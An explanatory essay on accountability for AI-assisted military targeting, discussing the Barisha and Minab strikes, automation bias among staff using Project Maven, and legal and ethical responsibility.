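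Official figures are less reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child who died in an airstrike near El Buur on 1 April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. U.S. Africa Command (2019) admitted the El Buur deaths a year after the strike, following a review prompted partly by Amnesty's questions. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. The strike happened after Maven's arrival, but no public evidence connects it to the software.

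A better test with recent strikes looks unlikely, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the command had announced at least 104 strikes for the year, about two-thirds as many as in the two years after Maven arrived.

### A vehicle at Barisha

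An attack in October 2019 shows how a detection by Maven can lead to a death. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound, and human observers had missed the vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

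Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his account of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's involvement became public only in Manson's book, nearly seven years after the strike.

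The program correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. Manson's account, as Shabibi relays it, doesn't establish whether the program labelled the vehicle as dangerous or how carefully the commander looked before he called in the helicopters. He may have deferred to the software, or he may have treated it like a warning from one of his own soldiers and reached the wrong conclusion himself.

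A developer could fairly count Barisha as a success for object detection, because the program found something people had overlooked. If the vehicle had carried fighters on their way to the compound, the same alert might have saved American lives. However, when software gets better at finding vehicles but nobody gets better at telling who is inside, commanders have to guess about more people.

### The school in Minab

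Tomahawk cruise missiles, not drones, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners choose in advance, so there was no sensor operator watching the building on camera who might have noticed the children. The case is still relevant to drone strikes because the military chooses and checks fixed targets for both in much the same way, and the mistake happened at that stage.

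The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Two missiles hit the school and its grounds while classes were in session. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation and the most detailed account of what went wrong, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News reporters, interviewed by NPR for WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.

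The building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the building from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters found that the school also had a website and was active on social media. Anyone with an internet connection could therefore have discovered that it was a school.

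### The note from 2019

One American intelligence analyst did discover it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg report, recounts that the analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none of them updated the database. The New York Times reported that the analyst had also told one other person, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

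The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, which is years behind schedule.

Outdated entries are a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. This suggests the military can correct its records when it makes that a priority, but not in the last few weeks before a war.

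All of this could have happened without AI. As in Uruzgan, someone had noticed the crucial fact and written it down, but it never reached the people who decided on the attack. In Uruzgan, though, the pilot heard the screeners' doubts and didn't pass one of them on. The analyst's remark about Minab seems to have gone no further because two computer systems weren't connected and nobody copied it from one to the other.

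### A thousand targets in a day

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

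The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though it is unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts specify.

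Under military doctrine, a commander can also order target vetting, a separate, optional process in which staff review the intelligence behind a target, new images, and any disagreements about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official thought it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, and Centcom did vet targets before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would normally also have looked over the targets in the last day or two, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images if something seemed odd. Nobody has established publicly whether anyone asked for such a comparison of the Minab site.

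Staff cuts had removed another possible check. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing who is likely to be there, and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Pete Hegseth, defence secretary under Trump, dismantled most of these teams. Several lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

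No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't compulsory. But ten people could not have studied 1,000 sites in depth in a few days, and the officials weren't sure a review would have raised questions about this one.

Much of this account depends on people whom Bloomberg does not name, describing an investigation that the Pentagon has not published:

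| Claim | Basis | Evidence open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The building had been a school for years | Satellite images, the school's website | Yes |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019 in an unconnected tool | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | No |
| Later reviews did not correct the database | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | No |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Unnamed officials in the investigation | No |
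| No civilian harm team reviewed the site | Unnamed officials in the investigation | No |
| Centcom's civilian harm team went from ten to one | Unnamed people, and a separate report by Politico | Partly |

The officials had direct knowledge of the investigation, and the New York Times independently reported some of the same failures. But the officials chose what to tell reporters, and said they were under constraints. They may also have had reasons to emphasise the software and the staff cuts more than their colleagues' mistakes.

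### Blaming people or blaming the software

In March 2026, before most of these details came out, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were responsible. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, also told Military Times that the AI was not the main problem, although he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

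They are right about where the wrong information came from. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have caught is weaker, because software that compares images needs a recent image and somebody to request the comparison. The AI that Centcom used handled this target, and the officials mention no alarm in their accounts.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is a reasonable defence if the people familiar with the contracts described them accurately. But after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Their addition shows that such a check was possible, though it was not an admission of fault.

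These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The former officials and Palantir explain how the school got on the list, while the officials in the investigation mostly explain why it stayed there. People created the wrong entry, and some of those who might have caught it apparently assumed that a program was checking for such errors.

If this is accurate, it is the clearest real example so far of an omission error. The Centcom staff seem to have been waiting for a warning that Maven was not designed to give, whereas the aid Skitka's students used was at least meant to announce events. Training the staff to be more sceptical of Maven's recommendations might have done little, because they needed someone to tell them plainly what Maven did not check.

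It is still hard to say how much this misplaced reliance contributed. Staff had reviewed the building several times in earlier years without correcting the entry, so a slower process might have ended the same way. Maven may have contributed more by making it possible to list 1,000 targets so quickly. If the military had been able to prepare only 200 targets for the first day, it might have left the compound for later, or someone might have had time to look at a new photograph. But the Guard's naval arm was high on Centcom's list, so the compound might have been among the 200 anyway.

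The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran blamed the United States as a whole. It concluded that the country had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. It found reasonable grounds to consider the strike and another American attack that day war crimes. The Defense Department declined to comment.

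The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to the officials, and by early March a preliminary internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Trump suggested without evidence that Iran had done it, and in July he said that it might never be possible to say what happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", which doesn't address the allegation that it hit them through carelessness.

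### The unreleased report

Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered a full investigation in March 2026 and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Investigators submitted their findings in April, according to Bloomberg's sources, and several months later officials described the report as nearly complete. The Pentagon continued to say the investigation was under way.

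*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress in July. That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, though this deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the report complete.

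In late November, after the elections, the Wattan News Agency's *Secrets of the Iran War* (2026), an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic, reported that Centcom had still not published the report and that Hegseth had not explained the strike. Publishing the report could settle several open questions, particularly whether anyone vetted the site and what the staff who relied on Maven had been told about it.

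### Reviewers who share a record

After a mistake like this, an obvious remedy is to add more reviewers. How much they help depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that three people check each target, and that each of them misses one wrong target in ten. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

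or one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same record, they may all miss the same targets. In the worst case, one wrong target in ten still gets past them, exactly as if there had been only one reviewer.

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 targets, of which 20 are actually civilian sites. Three independent reviewers would miss one of the 20 about once in 50 such campaigns. If all three relied on the same record, they would miss an average of two in every campaign.

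Real reviews will usually fall between these extremes. If half of each reviewer's misses come from the shared record and the rest from ordinary lapses, about one wrong target in 20 gets through, 50 times as many as with independent checks. Correcting the record would greatly reduce that number. Adding a fourth reviewer who uses the same record would have almost no effect, because three people rarely have an ordinary lapse over the same target.

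Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders were all part of the process for Minab, but much of it seems to have depended on one database entry. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard naval building is a military objective will say yes, which is legally sound. Checking the site against the no-strike list might not have helped either, because the same database holds both the national target lists and the no-strike lists. Each approval would also have made the next person more confident without adding any information about the building.

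A useful extra check has to draw on a separate source, such as a new satellite image or an internet search. The civilian harm teams could have provided one if they had mapped the area from fresh sources, but not if they had looked the site up in MIDB. Palantir's new functions have the same limitation. A program that searches only the intelligence already in Maven would probably not have found the analyst's 2019 remark, because the remark was in a tool that the targeting database couldn't read.

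Some targeting experts hope that software will do this job by comparing military records with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Software that uses different evidence may well catch more errors than another officer who reads the same entry. People could also make these comparisons, and at ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

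## Who can be held responsible in law and ethics

After a mistaken strike, reviewers who all relied on the same wrong record can each blame that record. This is usually a good defence in a criminal court, because most war crimes require proof of what a particular person intended and knew. A state can owe compensation without such proof, and a commander can deserve blame for a death even if no court would convict him. A hypothetical strike helps to distinguish criminal liability, state responsibility and moral blame.

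### One strike and four people

An army uses a program that scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and anyone above 80 can become a target. A man who repairs phones scores 84, because hundreds of handsets pass through his shop and some of his customers are militants. A drone crew kills him on an empty road as he walks home.

The developer's tests had found that one in ten people with scores above 80 were civilians, but four in ten among those who handle many phones. The army received both figures, the second in an annex. An analyst had 240 names to review in an eight-hour shift, which gave her two minutes for each. She saw the repairman's score and a line about frequent contact with known militants, and confirmed him. His call records would have shown short calls with all kinds of people, but reading one person's records takes about ten minutes.

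| Person | Did | Knew | Could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the program and reported its error rates | It often misjudged people who handle many phones | Whether anyone in the army had read the annex |
| Analyst | Confirmed the repairman as a target | His score and a one-line summary | His call records, though she had time for only 48 of her 240 names |
| Drone operator | Matched the man on the screen to a photograph and fired | The analyst and the commander had approved the target | Whether he was the man in the photograph, but not whether he was a militant |
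| Commander | Set the threshold and the workload, and approved the strike | About one name in ten was wrong | The annex, and how long a proper review takes |

The operator did her own task without error and killed the man she was supposed to kill. The analyst could have checked any of the names but not all of them, and nothing on her screen gave her a reason to check this one.

### Intent and knowledge

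The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, including Afghanistan and Palestine. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless a crime's definition says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009 the court's judges interpreted the awareness test as requiring that the person know the consequence is close to certain. For the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, the attacker must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

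*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies these rules to a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. The operator either authorises the shot or has the chance to stop it and doesn't. In both cases, if she believes the machine, she doesn't know that the people in the car are civilians, so she can't have intended to attack civilians. The same reasoning would clear the analyst and the operator in the repairman's case.

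An analyst who approves a strike on a civilian because a program wrongly identified him as a combatant has made what lawyers call a mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute, an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was unreasonable, although a prosecutor can argue that a belief was so unreasonable that nobody really held it. As a result, an analyst who trusts the program completely is less likely to be convicted than one who has doubts and approves the target anyway. There is a good reason to treat them differently, since the second analyst knew she might be killing a civilian. But an army that discourages its staff from doubting the software also makes them harder to prosecute.

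Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Tim McFarland to close part of this loophole by treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would cover an analyst who strongly suspects an innocent explanation but doesn't open the call records, so that she can deny having known. No ICC judgment has adopted this reading. Coco thinks that even if one did, the intent to make civilians the object of the attack could still be missing.

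The commander is harder to clear because he knew the error rate. For one strike, a 10% chance of killing a civilian is far from certainty. But if he approves 50 strikes from the same list, and the reviews catch none of the mistakes, the chance that at least one target is a civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A prosecutor could argue that he was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. His lawyer would answer that he meant every strike for a militant, and that an expected rate of mistakes doesn't make civilians the object of any attack. ICC judges have accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, which would help the prosecutor more if half the names were wrong. Nobody knows how a court would decide, since as of 2025 Bo found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting.

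Suppose instead that the repairman really was a militant and the missile killed his family with him. The relevant crime would be launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. According to Coco, a footnote to the court's definition of this crime requires the attacker to have actually judged the harm excessive. A commander who accepted a program's estimate that the house was nearly empty would not have made that judgement.

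### Recklessness and negligence

A reckless person foresees that something bad may happen and goes ahead anyway. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, as did the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, including in trials over the shelling of Sarajevo and Dubrovnik. The ICC's near-certainty standard appears to exclude recklessness. The two approaches could produce opposite verdicts on the commander, who knew that some of the names were wrong and approved them all.

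Under the wider standard, a court would have to decide which risks were justified. Almost every commander in a war knows that some of his targets may be mistakes, so if accepting that possibility were always a crime, hardly anyone could lawfully order an attack. The hypothetical commander could say that human analysts also get one name in ten wrong, but he would find it harder to explain why he gave the analyst two minutes for a check that takes ten.

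The American law professor Jens David Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". This would let a court convict the commander without pretending that he wanted to kill civilians. The offence would still not cover anyone who trusted the machine so fully that she never considered the risk. Coco points out that automation bias can rule out recklessness as well as intent.

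Negligence would cover such a person, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal laws, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence standard for crimes committed with automated or autonomous weapons, or even strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. Sentences could be lower than those for intentional crimes.

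He hopes this would make operators more careful and cites the early experiments on accountability, though he acknowledges that the evidence is disputed. In those experiments, accountability seemed to help people who had some way to check the machine. The analyst would still have only two minutes, even under threat of prison. Under strict liability, she might go to prison even if she worked as carefully as anyone could have, which would be hard to justify.

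American military law already punishes negligence. Neglect of duty is an offence, and a court-martial can convict without proof that the accused meant any harm. The strict definitions of war crimes therefore can't be the only reason for the lack of trials after mistaken strikes. Trials also depend on someone deciding to prosecute, and Bo lists a lack of political will among the causes, along with a common belief that some mistakes in war are unavoidable.

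### Superiors and programmers

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around the problem of intent because its "should have known" standard is much lower than actual knowledge. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known that forces under his effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

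Command responsibility normally applies only if the subordinates committed a crime. If the analyst and the operator made honest mistakes because they trusted the machine too much, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Their overtrust can therefore mean that he is not liable under this rule, though he remains liable for any crime he committed himself by giving the order.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have tried to loosen this requirement. They argue that a "crime" in this context could mean a forbidden act, whether or not anyone was at fault, so a commander might be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. Coco finds this appealing but notes that neither courts nor states have supported it. Their argument also depends on treating command responsibility as the commander's own failure of duty, separate from the subordinate's crime, and lawyers disagree about that.

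The developer is even further removed from the strike. A programmer who deliberately wrote unlawful targeting rules into the software could be guilty of a war crime, but this one disclosed the software's weakness. Bo expects courts to have trouble connecting a programmer's work to a death that happened much later and in another place. They would probably ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. She did foresee it, but she also warned the army, and the fact that it ignored her is a strong argument in her favour. If she had left out the 40% figure to win a contract, that would count against her.

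Bo also expects prosecutors to pay more attention to omissions. When people supervise a machine that proposes targets, their contribution to a wrongful death will often be a failure to supervise. A court would then have to establish what proper supervision required and whether the supervisor could have provided it.

### When the state is responsible but nobody is guilty

States answer for wrongful acts under different rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and the acts of its armed forces count as its own. The rules add no general requirement of a guilty mind, so whether intent matters depends on the obligation. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

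In the repairman's case, the state was obliged to do everything feasible to verify the target. The army held the call records and the annex, and it could have given analysts more time or fewer names. If those steps were feasible, the state broke its obligation. A lawyer for the repairman's family would not need to prove who should have taken those steps or what any of the four people was thinking. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike took the same approach when it found the United States at fault as a country.

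However, a state isn't legally responsible for every civilian death it causes. If the army had read the records and the annex, and the evidence still pointed clearly to a militant, it could argue that it had met its obligation. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state.

Enforcement is weak as well. Foreign courts usually can't hear claims against a state for what its forces did in a war, and the International Court of Justice can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to that court. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown, and the court never ruled on who had done wrong. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

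### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the ordinary view that we hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The maker of a conventional machine knows what it will do, but a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming either would therefore be unfair.

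In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered whether the programmer, the officer who sent the weapon into battle, or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned that the system could choose the wrong targets, and the officer can't predict which targets it will choose. Sparrow thought that people could not punish the machine in any meaningful sense. He believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

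One argument for holding the officer responsible is that he chose to use a weapon whose behaviour he couldn't predict. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders share responsibility for autonomous weapons because they set the conditions in which the weapons operate. Sparrow had already considered a similar argument, which compares these weapons to artillery. Officers already take responsibility for shells that may land in the wrong place, but he thought the comparison fails once a weapon really makes its own choices, because the officer would then be answering for decisions that weren't his.

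Sparrow's answer is weak when applied to a program that scores phone users. The commander knew roughly how many names on the list were wrong, even though he couldn't know which ones. If a manufacturer knows that one in ten of its brakes will fail, its directors are responsible for selling them, even though they can't say which cars will crash. The commander is responsible in the same way for using the list with so little checking.

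But he is responsible for taking an unjustified risk, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing a civilian. Part of the gap remains, because the repairman's family may feel that no single person deserves blame in proportion to his death. The same is true after many industrial accidents.

Another reply is that institutions can be responsible as institutions. The philosopher Isaac Taylor has defended a version of this view for autonomous weapons. In the repairman's case, the army as a whole had the information that the commander lacked, and it can pay compensation and change the workload even after the commander has retired. But everyone may then blame "the system". Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how this happens in ordinary strikes. The person who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander, and the commander trusts the information he received, so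 each can believe that the fault lies elsewhere. Blaming the institution is useful only if it leads to finding out who set the workload.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem of responsibility. The law has always left some wrongful deaths without a guilty person, such as when a soldier sincerely mistakes a car for a tank. Heller thinks a responsibility gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

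Bo replies to Heller in her article. She accepts that the older gap exists but sees no reason to treat it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make his comparison, because militaries don't publish reliable figures on human error, and an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new conflict.

Heller is right that an honest mistake has the same legal effect whether it came from a scout or a program, but his comparison leaves out repetition. A scout's mistake usually affects one attack, while a program that misjudges phone repairers will misjudge them in every town where the army uses it. Even if total errors fell, a lawyer would have a stronger case against someone who knew of a repeated error and left it uncorrected.

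### Blame for the nearest person

Elish warns of the opposite injustice with her idea of the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame can protect the technology and the organisation behind it in the same way. Bo quotes her research on aviation, which found that responsibility stayed with pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying.

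In a similar case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed the system and assigned one person to watch it alone for hours, which is the kind of monitoring that people in the flight simulations did badly.

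The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul fit Elish's pattern only in part. McHale blamed the Predator crew after the Uruzgan strike, but McChrystal also reprimanded battalion and brigade leaders. The Pentagon punished nobody after the Kabul strike. So far, the public record on American strikes gives more reason to worry about too little accountability than about scapegoats.

That could change if lawmakers adopted a negligence offence without considering whose negligence is easiest to prove. The analyst's computer would show that she spent two minutes on the repairman and never opened his records, but the commander's decision to give her 240 names might appear only in a staffing plan. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik uses the term "forced errors" for mistakes that a person does make but that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. The analyst's mistake was nearly a forced error, and a prosecutor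 who looked only at her computer would miss that.

### The American directive on autonomy

The main American rule on human judgement is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2024) explained that this requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must also do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

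The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to the design, testing and use of weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. This scope is the directive's biggest limit for cases like the repairman's. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out or prioritises possible targets for an operator, so software built into a weapon may be covered. But a separate program that produces a list for analysts isn't obviously a weapon system. The drone that killed the repairman could comply fully with the directive, because one person chose the target and another fired.

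The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, requires the Pentagon to rewrite it. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but in mid-September Military Times still described the 2023 version as the rule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since then, and it is unclear whether it has finished one.

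The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists controllable systems and clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. The memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would protect them if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The most useful update for accountability after a strike would state clearly whether the definitions include software that recommends targets.

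In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, describes the doctrine from a copy Bloomberg obtained. The doctrine tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. But it also foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

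Voluntary guidance has a mixed record inside the Pentagon. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, an office meant to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

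### International rules on automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, not just weapons. The more than 50 governments that have endorsed it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that their own defence staff should be able to audit how developers built the systems. The declaration isn't legally binding and gives victims no right to see an audit.

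Negotiations on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts has discussed automation bias for years. In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that included measures to reduce this bias among operators. Before the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

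The conference ended on 21 November with another two-year mandate. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and decisions under the treaty require consensus (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

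Even a binding protocol might not cover the repairman's case, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and a person approved the target in his case. If states want to regulate programs that recommend targets, they will probably have to mention them explicitly in the protocol or write separate rules.

### The approval button

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. On 16 September 2026, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, questioned how much such assurances prove.

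Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She explained that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought policymakers should ask how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions, as well as how autonomous it is.

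The commission opened the hearing with an incident from Kirkuk in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, and the American squad leader Nick Ellison was close enough to see panic in one man's eyes. He told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Both Ellison and the invented analyst had the authority to stop a strike, but Ellison had a reason to doubt that the men were attacking, while she saw no comparable reason on her screen to reject a name.

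The Pentagon's statement and the testimony can both be true. A person may approve every strike, as the official said, and still have no real chance to notice a mistake. Whether the person had that chance is a factual question whose answer varies from strike to strike, so general assurances or criticism cannot settle it.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also warned the commission against blaming AI for everything. If commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that decision. A record of the machine's behaviour would therefore be incomplete without the commanders' orders.

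### What a reviewer would need to see

After the repairman's death, an investigator with full access could answer most of the open questions from a handful of records:

| To find out | The investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Why the program flagged him | The exact version of the program, the data it received about him, and the threshold that day |
| Whether the army knew of the weakness | Test results for people like him, and a list of who received them |
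| What the analyst could see | A copy of her screen, including any warnings and links to evidence |
| What she did with it | The files she opened, the time she spent, and her reasons in her own words |
| Whether she had a fair chance | Her workload, her training, and any orders about speed or numbers |
| What happened to doubts | Messages from anyone who questioned the target, and who read them |
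| Who died | Video, witness accounts and a check of the victim's identity |

The army would have to save much of this before the strike. Chapa told the commission that small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. If the army has since updated the program or the repairman's data, running the program again may produce a score of 71, which would not explain the original score.

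Coco proposes that operators give a full explanation when they approve a machine's target or decide not to stop it. The explanation would help an investigator, and writing it might make the analyst look at the evidence. But with 240 names to review each shift, she would soon paste in the same sentence each time, and if software drafted the explanation for her, it would reveal little about what she thought.

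An investigator also cannot judge the reviews by counting rejections. Suppose analysts reject only two names in 1,000. That may be reasonable if the program is almost always right, but if 100 of the names are wrong, the analysts have caught at most two of them. A better test is to add the names of known civilians, with safeguards to prevent anyone from attacking them, and count how many the analysts catch. Doing this regularly would give an army much stronger evidence of human control than a signature.

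The Pentagon has, or used to have, some of the means to keep such records. Since September 2026, its software teams that use AI to write code have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover choosing targets, but it shows that the department considers this kind of record practical. But in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

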